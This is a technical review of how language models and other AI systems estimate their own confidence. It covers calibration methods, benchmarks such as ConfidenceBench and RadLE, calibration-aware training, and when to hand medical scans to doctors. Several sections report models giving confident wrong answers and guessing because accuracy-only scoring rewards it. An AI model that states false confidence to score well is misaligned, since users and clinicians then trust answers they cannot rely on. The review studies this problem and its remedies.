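The requirements for the detector have to be measurable. Developers might specify the share of unfamiliar inputs it must catch and the share of familiar inputs it may wrongly flag. They also need to show that it is fast enough. Few of the papers in the review report how long their detectors take to run, and even fewer report the longest time they could take. In Tempe, the braking needed to stop rose from about 0.4 g to 0.7 g in little more than a second, so a slow alarm could have come too late for gentle braking.

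Good detector scores are still not evidence that the car is safe. Hodge and colleagues point out that a system that works 99% of the time can cause serious harm in the remaining 1%. A safety case has to trace the effects of each error through the whole system, including the fallback. Uber would have had to show that an operator could take over within a second, and Waymo that its remote staff could cope when much of the fleet needed them at once.

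A long record of trips can't replace this analysis. Uber's test cars had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times before the crash. Even 50,000 trips without a death are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate as high as one death in about 17,000 trips. The record also provides little evidence about conditions that did not occur during those trips, and Hodge and colleagues list the car's performance outside its intended domain among the hardest things to estimate.

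Developers therefore have to test rare emergencies deliberately. After the power cut, Koopman told Cyprus Mail that regulators should require some proof that companies can handle an earthquake. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, called for backup remote operations in case of a catastrophic failure. But an earthquake could darken traffic lights, block roads and bring down the mobile network at the same time, leaving even extra remote staff unable to reach the cars. A convincing test would have to include cars that get no response from remote staff.

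## Language models asked how sure they are

A user can ask a language model how sure it is, but the reply is generated text like any other, and nothing guarantees that answers marked "90% sure" are right 90% of the time. A language model writes in *tokens*, which are words or parts of words, and it chooses each one by estimating the probability of every possible next token. Developers first train the model to predict a huge collection of text (*pretraining*), then adjust it to follow instructions and solve problems (*post-training*). Post-training often damages the good calibration (the match between confidence and accuracy) that pretraining tends to produce.

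### Where a confidence can come from

Researchers can calculate a confidence from the probabilities that the model computes as it writes. The probability of an answer y to a question x is the product of the probabilities of its T tokens:

p(y | x) = p(y_1 | x) × p(y_2 | x, y_1) × … × p(y_T | x, y_1, …, y_(T−1))

If a model gives each of an answer's four tokens a probability of 90%, the whole answer has a probability of 0.9⁴, or about 66%. The product shrinks as answers get longer, so researchers often take its T-th root, where T is the number of tokens, which gives 90% here. Companies often withhold these probabilities for commercial models. The method also underrates an answer that the model could phrase in several ways. If the model gives "Paris" 60% and "The capital is Paris" 35%, it gives Paris 95% in total, but the method scores each phrasing separately.

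Token probabilities are even less informative for models that reason before answering. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) found that such a model usually settles on an answer during its reasoning, so the tokens of its final answer have probabilities close to 100%. The model in the study answered 63% of questions correctly, but its token probabilities overstated this by about 36 percentage points. The probabilities were still useful for ranking answers, since when a right answer was randomly paired with a wrong one, the right answer had the higher probability 72% of the time.

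Asking a model to state its confidence as a percentage requires no access to its internals and works for almost any task. According to *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026), models trained to follow instructions sometimes state percentages that are better calibrated than their token probabilities. But the percentages change with the wording of the request. When a percentage is unreliable, the model may have no internal sign of its uncertainty, or it may have one and fail to express it.

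Another method is to ask the same question several times and see how often the answers agree. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, give an example where this would work. They asked DeepSeek-V3, an openly available model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. Agreement is less reliable when the model repeats the same mistake. Asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", the model answered 2 or 3 in all ten attempts, although the right answer is 1. Repeating the question also takes more computing. *CaliDist* (Jawad and Caragea, 2026) reports that a stable estimate typically takes 10 to 40 runs.

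*Semantic entropy*, which Kuhn and colleagues introduced in 2023, groups repeated answers by meaning before measuring how much they vary:

H = −Σ p(c) log₂ p(c)

Here p(c) is the share of answers with meaning c. Suppose a model answers the question "What is the capital of Australia?" ten times:

| Answer as written | Times | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| "Canberra" | 4 | Canberra |
| "It's Canberra" | 2 | Canberra |
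| "The capital is Canberra" | 1 | Canberra |
| "Sydney" | 2 | Sydney |
| "Melbourne" | 1 | Melbourne |

If each wording counts separately, there are five groups and the entropy is 2.12 bits. Grouping by meaning gives Canberra seven answers, Sydney two and Melbourne one, so the entropy falls to 0.360 + 0.464 + 0.332 = 1.16 bits. The difference came only from wording. A second model usually groups the answers by checking whether they imply each other, so its mistakes affect the entropy.

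A *probe* is a small classifier that reads the model's *activations*, the numbers inside the network as it processes a question, and estimates whether the answer will be right. It needs only one run of the model per question, but developers must have access to the network and past answers marked right or wrong. Its main weakness is that it may not work on questions unlike those it learned from. In Damani and colleagues' tests, one probe's calibration error was 10 percentage points on familiar kinds of question and 38 points on other datasets.

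None of these methods reliably catches a wrong answer that the model gives every time. If all ten answers had been "Sydney", the semantic entropy would have been zero, the same as for ten correct answers. Jawad and Caragea try to expose such errors by adding misleading text to the question, such as "Wikipedia claims the answer is" followed by a different answer. Their method then lowers the model's confidence if the misleading text changes its answer or confidence. On seven classification benchmarks and six models, this cut the average calibration error from 23 to 7 points. The method needs a fixed list of possible answers and a labelled sample to decide how much to lower the confidence. It would still miss errors that the misleading text doesn't affect, and it would make an easily swayed model look unsure of correct answers.

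### How post-training changes calibration

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) reported that large models were fairly well calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions when the questions were suitably formatted. They also trained models to predict whether they would answer a question correctly, but these predictions were less well calibrated on unfamiliar kinds of task.

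OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 showed that the pretrained model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions but much less so after reinforcement learning. In this common form of post-training, the model produces answers and training makes highly rewarded ones more likely.

Pretraining minimises the logarithmic score, a proper scoring rule, and Kalai and colleagues use this to explain why pretrained models are often calibrated. If a model gave too much total probability to its high-probability texts, scaling those probabilities all down slightly would improve its score, and successful training leaves no such easy improvement. Post-training rewards other things, such as correct final answers or replies that people like, so this pressure towards calibration disappears.

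Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense looked at the public reports for nine recent models or model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. They found results on dozens of benchmarks but none on calibration, though they say they may have missed isolated cases. Users of these models therefore depend on outsiders to test calibration.

### Why guessing pays

Even a perfectly calibrated pretrained model makes false statements. Suppose it has never seen a particular person's birthday and gives each of 365 dates an equal probability. Any date it writes has a 364 in 365 chance of being wrong. The token probabilities show this uncertainty, but the reader sees only a date. Such a confident and plausible falsehood is called a *hallucination*.

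Kalai and colleagues estimate a minimum error rate for pretrained models on facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, they expect the model to get at least 20% of birthday questions wrong. The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing, who used the share of things seen exactly once to estimate the share not seen at all. A model could still avoid hallucinating by saying "I don't know" whenever a fact is missing, which leaves open why post-training hasn't taught models to do so.

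Their answer is that most tests reward guessing. A test that measures only accuracy gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Even a guess with a 10% chance of being right then earns 0.1 points on average, while declining earns nothing. They examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, could give partial credit, but possibly less than it gives a fair answer containing a hallucination.

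Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold t in the instructions and penalise errors accordingly. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs

penalty = t / (1 − t)

With a 75% threshold, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The paper prints 2, but its formula gives 3.) If the probability of being right is p, the expected score for answering is p − 3(1 − p), which is above zero only if p is more than 75%. A model that is 90% sure has an expected score of 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 points and should answer, while one that is 60% sure has an expected score of 0.6 − 1.2 = −0.6 and should decline. This is Chow's abstention rule in another form. An error scores 4 points less than a right answer and an abstention scores 1 point less, so the threshold is 1 − 1/4, or 75%.

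Suppose two models can each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly without guessing, and have a 25% chance of guessing each of the other 40 correctly. One model declines those 40 questions and the other guesses them all.

| Scoring | Cautious model | Bold model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy only | 60 | 70 |
| Errors cost 3 points | 60 | 70 − 3 × 30 = −20 |

Testers can also vary the threshold, because the instructions state it. A model that is 80% sure of an answer should give it when the threshold is 50% or 75% and decline when the threshold is 90%. Kalai and colleagues call this *behavioural calibration*. Testers can check it without asking the model for a percentage, by comparing accuracy and error rates at different thresholds.

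### Objections to the argument

The idea that tests reward guessing isn't new, as The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI Researchers Have Discovered Why Language Models Hallucinate* points out. The article says what is new is the claim that changes to training and evaluation could fix the problem. Kalai and colleagues themselves mention older versions of the American SAT and several Indian entrance exams that took off points for wrong answers.

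A more serious objection is that the penalty gives the model an incentive to use its confidence well but doesn't make that confidence accurate. An overconfident model would still answer too often and lose points, like the one in the rain example. Training under the new rule might make its confidence more accurate, but the argument from incentives doesn't show by how much, or whether the improvement would extend to new subjects.

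It is also unclear how much of the problem comes from benchmark scoring. Developers choose their own training rewards, and public leaderboard scores are only one influence on that choice. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a post accompanying the paper, reports significantly fewer hallucinations in GPT-5, so developers can make progress while the main benchmarks still reward guessing.

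Kalai and colleagues concede several limits. The ideal penalty for a wrong answer depends on how much harm the error would do, which differs between users, so any standard threshold is somewhat arbitrary. Their three categories of right, wrong and "I don't know" treat a biography with one false date the same as one that is entirely invented. They also leave out other ways to express doubt, such as giving a season instead of a date or asking the user a question. Connecting the model to a search engine reduces hallucinations, but accuracy-only scoring still rewards a guess when the search finds nothing.

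### Rewarding honest confidence

Damani and colleagues tested whether a different training reward would produce better-calibrated models. Their method, *reinforcement learning with calibration rewards* (RLCR), has the model give an answer and a confidence q after reasoning about both. The reward is

reward = c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The squared part is the Brier score. A right answer with 90% confidence earns 0.99, a wrong one with 90% confidence earns −0.81, and a wrong one with 10% confidence earns −0.01.

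The reward encourages both honesty and accuracy. Because the Brier score is a proper scoring rule, a model whose answer has probability p of being right maximises its expected reward by stating p. That expected reward is p − p(1 − p) = p², which rises with p, so the model also does best to choose the answer most likely to be right.

The Brier score would be a bad reward by itself, because a model could avoid any penalty by deliberately answering wrongly and stating 0% confidence. Under RLCR, this strategy gets a reward of 0, which is less than the expected reward of p² for an honest answer with any chance p of being right. The logarithmic score is also a proper scoring rule, but it could not replace the Brier score here. An honest answer with a 50% chance of being right would then have an expected reward of 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19, which is less than the 0 for a deliberate error.

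The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions require facts from several paragraphs. They removed some or all of the relevant paragraphs from two thirds of the questions to create uncertainty. They then tested the model on six other datasets, covering trivia, mathematics, science and common sense. The table compares RLCR with ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewards only correct answers. Calibration errors are in percentage points.

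| Method | HotpotQA: accuracy | HotpotQA: calibration error | Other datasets: accuracy | Other datasets: calibration error | Other datasets: Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 39.7% | 53 | 53.3% | 40 | 0.41 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 63.0% | 37 | 53.9% | 46 | 0.46 |
| Same, with a probe | 63.0% | 10 | 53.9% | 38 | 0.38 |
| Same, with a second language model trained to judge answers | 63.0% | 7 | 53.9% | 24 | 0.27 |
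| RLCR | 62.1% | 3 | 56.2% | 21 | 0.21 |

After ordinary reinforcement learning, the model's stated confidence was almost useless. On HotpotQA, its calibration error and Brier score were both 0.37, and its confidence was no better than chance at ranking right answers above wrong ones. A model that was right 63% of the time and always stated 100% confidence would get the same results.

RLCR almost eliminated the calibration error on HotpotQA with little loss of accuracy, but the improvement was much smaller on the other datasets. A model that answered 56% of those questions correctly and always stated 56% confidence would have a Brier score of about 0.25, not much worse than RLCR's 0.21. When trained on mathematics problems instead, RLCR had a calibration error of 10 points on mathematics and 25 on other subjects, compared with 26 and 49 for ordinary reinforcement learning.

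The reward mattered more than the extra reasoning about uncertainty. When the researchers told the RLCR model to skip that reasoning, its calibration error on the other datasets rose only from 21 to 26 points. Adding such reasoning to the ordinary model cut its error from 46 to 39. Damani and colleagues caution that the remaining errors are often high and that a model trained with RLCR can still be highly confident in contradictory answers. For example, if a model is 70% sure of one date for someone's birthday and 60% sure of another, at least one figure must be too high.

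Under RLCR, declining to answer is never worthwhile, because p² is never negative. The user sets the confidence threshold and can ignore answers below it. *RL-ARC* (October 2026) also builds the Brier score into the reward, and uses the confidence the model states during its reasoning as well as at the end.

### How well recent models do

*ConfidenceBench* tests whether leading models can state their confidence accurately without special training. ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues (2026) put 200 multiple-choice questions to 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, three times each. The questions cover spatial reasoning, precise arithmetic, the exact wording of well-known texts, and facts unavailable to the models, such as the colour of a kiosk in Madrid on a given day. Each question has four options, so a model that guesses at random and states 25% confidence has an expected Brier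 score of 0.25 × 0.75² + 0.75 × 0.25² = 0.1875.

Five of the 15 models scored worse than this, so their stated confidence was less useful than stating complete uncertainty every time. The worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367, although it was one of the newest Google models in the test. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best, both scoring 0.103. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview also had the highest accuracy, at 82.7%. Larger models generally did better than smaller ones in the same family.

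One volunteer, who had internet access and one minute per question, scored 0.105, slightly worse than the best two models. This is weak evidence that the models are better calibrated than people, because only one person was tested and a single confident mistake in 200 questions can add as much as 0.005 to the score, which is more than the difference of 0.002.

On the supposedly unknowable questions, the better models usually stated 25% confidence but unexpectedly picked the right option far more often than that, so their caution, though reasonable, counted as underconfidence. The human tester was right only 28% of the time. The options may have contained clues that helped the models choose correctly without raising their stated confidence.

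A benchmark like this compares each forecast with a single outcome, so it can't show whether 80% was the right probability for a particular question. Dai, Tang and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem in *ProbabilityBench* by inventing worlds whose probabilities they can calculate exactly. The models read short memos about a submitted paper, a company's finances or an AI system suspected of leaking a secret. Each memo leaves out some of the facts that determine the outcome. The models have to learn how each world works from example memos with their outcomes, 25 of them in the main comparison.

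In one memo, the exact probability that a company will default is 12.3%. The benchmark measures how far a model's probability q is from the exact probability p with the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*:

KL = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln[(1 − p)/(1 − q)]

A perfect score is 0. A model that stated 5% would score about 0.04, and one that stated 1% would score about 0.20. If the company then survived, an ordinary test would give the better score to the model that stated 1%.

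None of the 16 models was best in every world. GPT-5.6 Terra came closest to the exact probabilities for papers, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 came closest for company defaults and leaks. Half of the models were "decision models", such as Jev and Perplexity Decider, which specialise in choosing between options instead of writing text. Most of the models with the best accuracy for their price were decision models. But the test mainly measures how well a model estimates noise in an invented world, which is different from estimating how likely its factual answers are to be correct.

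Dai and colleagues also used the exact probabilities to test the measures of calibration themselves. One measure, based on errors within subgroups of cases, showed some error even for the true probabilities, because each subgroup contained a limited number of random outcomes. A small calibration error in a small test may therefore be due to chance rather than the model.

### Confidence when a model's knowledge changes

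A model can be well calibrated just by recognising which questions are usually hard. *Evaluating Persistent Calibration Under Evolving Model Knowledge* (Wang, Hofweber and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model's confidence tracks what it knows by comparing versions of the same model saved at different points in pretraining. It used questions that one version answered correctly and another incorrectly. An estimate based only on a question's difficulty would be the same for both versions.

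The September study tested three open models on questions from TriviaQA and the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. The researchers measured confidence by how much a model's likely answers agreed in meaning. They also trained models to state their confidence, using early versions for training and later ones for testing. For comparison, they trained estimators directly on the later versions, which a developer could do only by collecting new marked answers after each change to the model.

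For one model, Marin 8B, agreement did almost as well as the specially trained estimator on all the *Jeopardy!* questions, ranking a right answer above a wrong one in 88.6% of pairs, compared with the estimator's 89.0%. On the questions where the model's knowledge had changed, agreement scored 76.0% and the estimator 82.5%. When two versions' answers to the same question were compared, agreement gave the right answer the higher confidence in only about 63% to 68% of cases, depending on the model and dataset, where guessing would give 50%.

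When an early version's confidence scores were reused for a later version's TriviaQA answers, they still ranked the right answer above the wrong one in about 83% to 85% of pairs. The scores were computed without using the later version or its answers. They work because versions of a model tend to know the same common facts and miss the same obscure ones. A model can therefore earn much of its score on an ordinary calibration test by recognising hard questions, which is useful but isn't self-knowledge.

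Asking another model to judge the answers doesn't solve the problem either. A fixed judge with about 8 billion adjustable values did as well as the specially trained estimator on the smallest model, Olmo 3 7B. It fell behind on the larger models, probably because it could answer fewer of the questions correctly itself. Training one estimator on several versions at once helped. But on biomedical questions, even the estimators trained on the later versions lost most of their advantage.

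### What counts as unfamiliar to a language model

Researchers who test image classifiers can choose inputs unlike the training pictures because they know what those pictures were. Developers of leading language models usually don't disclose the vast amount of text they train on, so outsiders can't easily tell whether a question is new to a model. Studies therefore use "out of distribution" to mean different things.

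Damani and colleagues use the term for datasets they left out of their reinforcement learning, but Qwen2.5 may have seen similar or identical questions during pretraining. The results show that calibration learned on one kind of question carries over only partly to others, but not how the model would do on a subject it had never encountered.

A fact can also be unfamiliar because it appears rarely or never in the training text. A person's birthday may appear in only one obituary, and the colour of a kiosk may appear nowhere. A question about such a fact can use ordinary wording, so a detector that looks for unusual text would miss it. This resembles Young's example of rare regions of the data, where more of the same text may add little.

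When a model fails on an odd question, unfamiliarity may not be the cause. Kalai and colleagues discuss DeepSeek-V3's failure to count the Ds in "DEEPSEEK". The model receives the word as a few tokens, roughly D, EEP, SEE and K, rather than as separate letters. DeepSeek-R1, a related model that reasons step by step, spells out the word and counts correctly. They conclude that DeepSeek-V3's error probably has more to do with its weaker method than with the novelty of the question.

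Researchers have several ways to reduce this uncertainty about the training data. ConfidenceBench keeps its questions private so that they don't end up in training data, and ProbabilityBench uses questions about invented worlds. Wang and colleagues used models whose developers publish versions from different stages of training, which at least shows when a model's answers change. None of these is a complete solution, since a private question may still concern a well-documented fact. Researchers who claim that a model is calibrated on unfamiliar questions should therefore specify whether the subject, the wording or the fact is new.

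### Questions with several right answers

Most tests of uncertainty use questions with one right answer, so disagreement between a model's answers is a sign of ignorance. But many real questions have several right answers. In *The Illusion of Certainty*, Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025) compare two questions: which hormone a person with type 1 diabetes lacks, and which medicine to take for type 2 diabetes. The answer to the first is insulin, but even a well-informed model could vary its answer to the second, because several medicines are plausible.

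The researchers collected 3,021 questions with several possible answers and estimated how often each answer should occur. Since the models' training data are not public, they counted how often the English Wikipedia supports each answer. For a question about one essential component of the fire triangle, they counted 32 mentions of fuel, 31 of heat and 25 of oxygen, which gives frequencies of 36%, 35% and 29%. Counts from two other large text collections gave similar results. They defined a model's epistemic uncertainty as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between these frequencies and the model's own.

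The study then tested semantic entropy, token probabilities, probes and an ensemble of different models. Each method's score is the share of question pairs in which it correctly identified the question with the higher epistemic uncertainty, so guessing would score 50%. On TriviaQA, where each question has one right answer, the methods scored between 65% and 91%. They scored 49% to 65% on one set of ambiguous questions and 56% to 67% on another. The ensemble fell from at least 85% on TriviaQA to about 50% on the first ambiguous set and about 59% on the second.

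The fire triangle shows why semantic entropy fails to measure epistemic uncertainty. A model that answers fuel, heat and oxygen with exactly the estimated frequencies has a semantic entropy of 1.58 bits but no epistemic uncertainty. If heat were the only right answer, the same model would have the same entropy, but its epistemic uncertainty would be −log₂ 0.35, or about 1.5 bits. Tomov and colleagues prove that no calculation based only on the model's answer probabilities can distinguish the two cases. Disagreement between the models in an ensemble can mislead in a similar way. Three models that are each certain of a different answer disagree completely, but their average is almost exactly right for the fire triangle.

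There is no such proof for probes, which read the network's activations instead of its answers. Their scores on the ambiguous questions were also low, but the experiments covered only three families of fairly small models. The study didn't test the percentages that models give when asked how sure they are.

The definition of epistemic uncertainty is also stricter than many users need. A model that always answers "oxygen" is always right, but it counts as highly uncertain because it never mentions heat or fuel. The results therefore show that the methods are poor at detecting when a model's answers differ from the frequencies in its sources, not that they fail to detect wrong answers. This distinction matters less for the diabetes question, where a patient would want to know about the other medicines.

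Tomov and colleagues suggest building uncertainty into training instead of extracting it afterwards. One recent approach trains a model to predict two answers to the same question together. If the model has already learned that fuel, heat and oxygen are all possible answers, one source's answer of "fuel" shouldn't change its prediction for the next source. If it hasn't, the first answer gives it new information and its prediction should change. The size of that change measures the model's lack of knowledge, even when a question has several right answers.

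## Radiology's Last Exam and the decision to hand a case to a doctor

A hospital could use a model's stated confidence to decide which scans the model reports alone and which a doctor must read. Radiology's Last Exam, or RadLE, tests whether language models that accept images are ready for this. The CRASH Lab at Ashoka University in India introduced it in Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues (2025), *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)*. The first version had 50 difficult cases. Radiologists got 83% right, trainees 45%, and the best model at the time 30%. Two months later, the lab reported in *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (2025) that Google's newest model had reached 51%. These figures measure how often a model is right, but a hospital also needs to know whether the model's stated confidence is lower when it is wrong.

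### Three measures with three different leaders

RadLE 2.0, released in 2026, added confidence ratings to the test. According to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*, the lab gave 200 cases to 16 models and a panel of radiologists. The models rated their confidence in each diagnosis from 0 to 4 and could also answer "I don't know". A high-confidence diagnosis earns 10 points if it is right and loses 10 if it is wrong, while "I don't know" scores zero. Out of a maximum of 2,000 points, the radiologists scored 988.7 and the best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, scored 758.

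Google's Gemini 3 Pro had the highest accuracy, while Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 led the handover index, which combines how reliable a model's own answers are, how many cases it answers, and how well it passes uncertain cases to a specialist. Three invented models, all fully confident in every answer they give, show how different models can lead on different measures.

| Model | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" | Accuracy over all 200 cases | Points | Errors among its answers |
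|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 110 | 90 | 0 | 55% | 200 | 45% |
| B | 100 | 30 | 70 | 50% | 700 | 23% |
| C | 70 | 5 | 125 | 35% | 650 | 7% |

Model A is the most accurate and B has the most points, but a hospital with enough radiologists to read 125 of the 200 cases would probably prefer C.

In the real test, Gemini 3 Pro was nearly as accurate as the radiologists, yet every model scored at least 230 points below them. Gemini must therefore have lost most of those points through its confidence, by being sure of wrong diagnoses or unsure of right ones. The Decoder reports that several leading models made many wrong diagnoses with high confidence. Openly available models and specialised medical models attempted nearly every case and were frequently wrong. According to the lab, several models would have scored much better if they had declined more often.

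### Why the scoring may reward full confidence

The Decoder describes equal gains and losses for answers with high confidence, but doesn't list the points for the lower levels. Suppose that gains and losses are equal at every level, so that an answer with g points at stake earns g if it is right and loses g if it is wrong. If the probability of being right is p, the expected score is

p × g − (1 − p) × g = (2p − 1) × g

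When p is above 50%, this is positive and grows with g, so the model scores highest by claiming full confidence. When p is below 50%, it scores highest by answering "I don't know". The middle levels are never the best choice, even if the points don't rise in proportion to confidence.

A model with a 60% chance of being right on each of the 200 cases would average 400 points if it reported full confidence every time. It would average only 200 if it reported a middle level worth 5 points, even though that level describes a 60% chance better. A rule like this is therefore not a proper scoring rule for the confidence levels. It mainly tests whether a model can tell if its chance of being right is above or below 50%.

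The actual rule might avoid the problem by treating the lower levels differently. For example, if a half-confident answer gained 6 points when right and lost 2 when wrong, it would be the best choice whenever the chance of being right was between 25% and 67%. The lab has announced a full paper, which should settle the question. Until then, the gap between models and radiologists is hard to interpret. If the radiologists used the middle levels to express doubt and the rule penalised them for it, their advantage over the models is larger than the scores show.

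Even if the lower confidence levels work well, the highest level has a problem. A right answer there gains as many points as a wrong one loses, so a fully confident answer scores better on average than "I don't know" whenever it is more likely right than wrong. That 50% threshold is lenient for medicine, compared with the 95% threshold in the earlier example of a missed diagnosis. A model could score 760 by answering 76 cases correctly and declining 124, or by answering all 200 with full confidence and giving 138 right diagnoses and 62 wrong ones.

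### Error against answer rate

In *selective prediction*, a model answers only when its confidence is above a threshold. For a fuller picture, researchers lower the threshold step by step and record the answer rate and the *selective error*, the share of given answers that are wrong. The table shows this for ten invented scans, ordered from highest to lowest confidence.

| Threshold | Result on the scan added | Answer rate | Selective error |
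|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Right | 10% | 0% |
| 97% | Right | 20% | 0% |
| 95% | Right | 30% | 0% |
| 92% | Wrong | 40% | 25% |
| 90% | Right | 50% | 20% |
| 85% | Right | 60% | 17% |
| 80% | Wrong | 70% | 29% |
| 75% | Right | 80% | 25% |
| 65% | Wrong | 90% | 33% |
| 55% | Wrong | 100% | 40% |

Plotting the last two columns gives the *selective prediction curve*. A hospital that tolerates 5% errors could let this model answer 30% of the scans, while one that tolerates 20% could let it answer 60%. The average height of the curve summarises how well the model's confidence ranks the cases. It is about 19% here, compared with 11% for a perfect ranking, which would put all six right answers first, and about 40% for a random ranking.

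The curve depends only on the order of the cases, so tied confidence scores are a problem. If the model had stated 95% confidence for each of the five scans it was surest about, any threshold would accept either all five, including the wrong one, or none of them. The hospital that tolerates 5% errors could then use none of the model's answers.

Sabbaghziarani, Ghazvinian and colleagues (2026), in *Answer or Defer?*, found much the same problem in real models. They showed eight openly available models 3,888 single slices from brain MRI scans. Of these, 1,206 came from patients who had been treated for glioma, a type of brain tumour, and the rest came from healthy volunteers. The models were asked whether each slice showed a tumour or other gross abnormality, and how confident they were from 0 to 100. Most of the models gave hundreds of slices the same confidence value.

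On the patients' slices, no threshold for any model selected answers with an error rate of 5% or less, even though the researchers chose the thresholds after seeing the results, which should have made the models' results look better. With an error rate of up to 10% allowed, Gemma-4-12B could answer 24% of the slices, and no other model could answer more than 2.5%. With up to 20% allowed, Qwen3.6-27B could answer 58%, Gemma 48%, and every other model less than 4%.

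The models' confidence depended mostly on which answer they gave. Gemma's confidence averaged about 97% when it reported a tumour and about 90% when it reported none, whether or not the answer was right. A confidence threshold therefore mainly separated "tumour" answers from "no tumour" answers. Accepting every "tumour" answer from Gemma, regardless of confidence, would have covered 52% of the slices at the 20% tolerance, more than the best threshold did.

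The right answers came from outlines that experts had drawn using several kinds of scan, so some abnormalities may have been invisible on the slice the model saw. The researchers repeated the test for four models, using only larger abnormalities and slices well away from any outline. No threshold met the 5% limit even then, although one model's answer rate at the 20% limit rose from 2.5% to 56%. The study covers only stated confidence, and Sabbaghziarani and colleagues cite other work in which probes and token probabilities often gave safer results on medical images.

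### Why a threshold may fail at another hospital

A threshold can stop working at another hospital just because fewer patients there are ill. Gemma detected 61.6% of the patients' abnormal slices and correctly cleared 70.2% of their normal ones. The table applies those two rates to 1,000 slices at two invented hospitals.

| | Cancer clinic | General hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Slices with an abnormality | 700 | 100 |
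| Correct "tumour" answers | 431 | 62 |
| False "tumour" answers | 89 | 268 |
| Share of "tumour" answers that are wrong | 17% | 81% |

The clinic might reasonably set a threshold that lets Gemma's "tumour" answers through, because their error rate is within a 20% limit. At the general hospital, the same threshold would let through mostly false alarms, even though Gemma's stated confidence would still be about 97%. The label shift described at the start here affects a rule for deciding which patients see a doctor.

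Sabbaghziarani and colleagues obtained the 17% and 81% by reweighting one set of slices, not by applying a threshold from one real hospital at another. Their comparison between patients and healthy volunteers is more direct, though these are two populations rather than two hospitals. For all eight models, the correlation between confidence and correctness was positive in one group and negative in the other, although for some models the correlations were close to zero. The volunteers' images also came from different scanners and still showed the skull, so the groups differed in more than their share of ill people.

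A test on the wrong population can favour the worst models. InternVL2.5-8B was wrong on only about 4% of the volunteers' slices, so it could have answered them all and stayed within the 5% error limit, but it missed 58% of the patients' abnormal slices. Qwen2.5-VL-7B met the 20% limit on the volunteers without declining any slices, but it missed 96% of the patients' abnormal slices because it almost never reported a tumour.

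Hospitals also differ in how early they see a disease. The models found only 3% to 46% of the smallest abnormalities, depending on the model, but their average confidence was almost the same for small and large ones. Qwen3.6-27B detected nearly twice as large a share of the largest abnormalities as of the smallest, while its confidence rose only from 95% to 96%. At a hospital that sees patients earlier in the disease, the models would therefore probably miss more tumours without referring many more cases to doctors, so the hospital would have little warning.

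Some models don't decline to answer even when the scan is missing. *Evaluating Cross-Signal Coherence in Mammography Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested models on breast X-rays, then replaced the X-ray with a blank picture, an unrelated photograph or nothing. When asked to rate how suspicious the image looked, with "none of the above" as an option, InternVL and Qwen chose that option 75% to 100% of the time. Lingshu chose it for the unrelated photograph but not for a blank or missing image. MedGemma, which its developers adapted for medicine, never chose it for the meaningless images in that task. A hospital can check for a missing file with ordinary software, but a model that fails this test is unlikely to detect subtler problems, such as a badly positioned patient.

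### When the doctor may also be wrong

Handing over a case helps only if the doctor is likely to do better. *Learning to defer* takes this into account by estimating the doctor's errors as well as the model's. Suppose an error costs W, and asking the doctor costs A. If the model is right with probability p and the doctor with probability d, the model should answer when

(1 − p) × W < (1 − d) × W + A

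which rearranges to

p > d − A/W

For a perfect doctor, d is 1 and this becomes the ordinary abstention rule. The cases in the table are invented, and the table uses the earlier penalties of 100 for an error and 5 for a referral.

| Case | Model right | Doctor right | Expected cost: model | Expected cost: doctor | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear fracture | 97% | 99% | 3 | 6 | Model |
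| Blurred scan | 80% | 95% | 20 | 10 | Doctor |
| Rare disease | 60% | 50% | 40 | 55 | Model |

An ordinary confidence threshold of 95% would send the rare disease case to the doctor, who is more likely than the model to get it wrong. The deferral rule keeps the case with the model, but a 40% chance of error is still too high. This patient needs another test or a different specialist, and a system that can only choose between the model and this doctor offers neither, even when it picks the better of the two.

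Doctors make confident mistakes on hard cases. In *80% Confidence, Only 37% Success*, the Israeli news site ynet (2026) reported on a study by the University of Haifa, the Technion and the Rambam medical centre, in which the share of correct diagnoses fell to about 37% on difficult X-rays while the professionals' confidence stayed very high. Eyal Berkovich, of Haifa and Rambam, attributed this to a human limitation in decision-making, not a lack of professionalism. RadLE's radiologists also scored less than half of the available points. The cases a model hands over are likely to be harder than average, so a doctor's usual accuracy may be too high a value for d.

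Asking a second model can't easily replace asking a doctor. *ClinEdge* (2026) tested leading models on 32 deliberately difficult patient cases, and all of them got the same third of the cases wrong. They answered these cases as fluently and confidently as the ones they got right, and their mistakes were so alike that checking one company's model against another's would offer little protection. Ensembles have the same weakness when every member shares an error.

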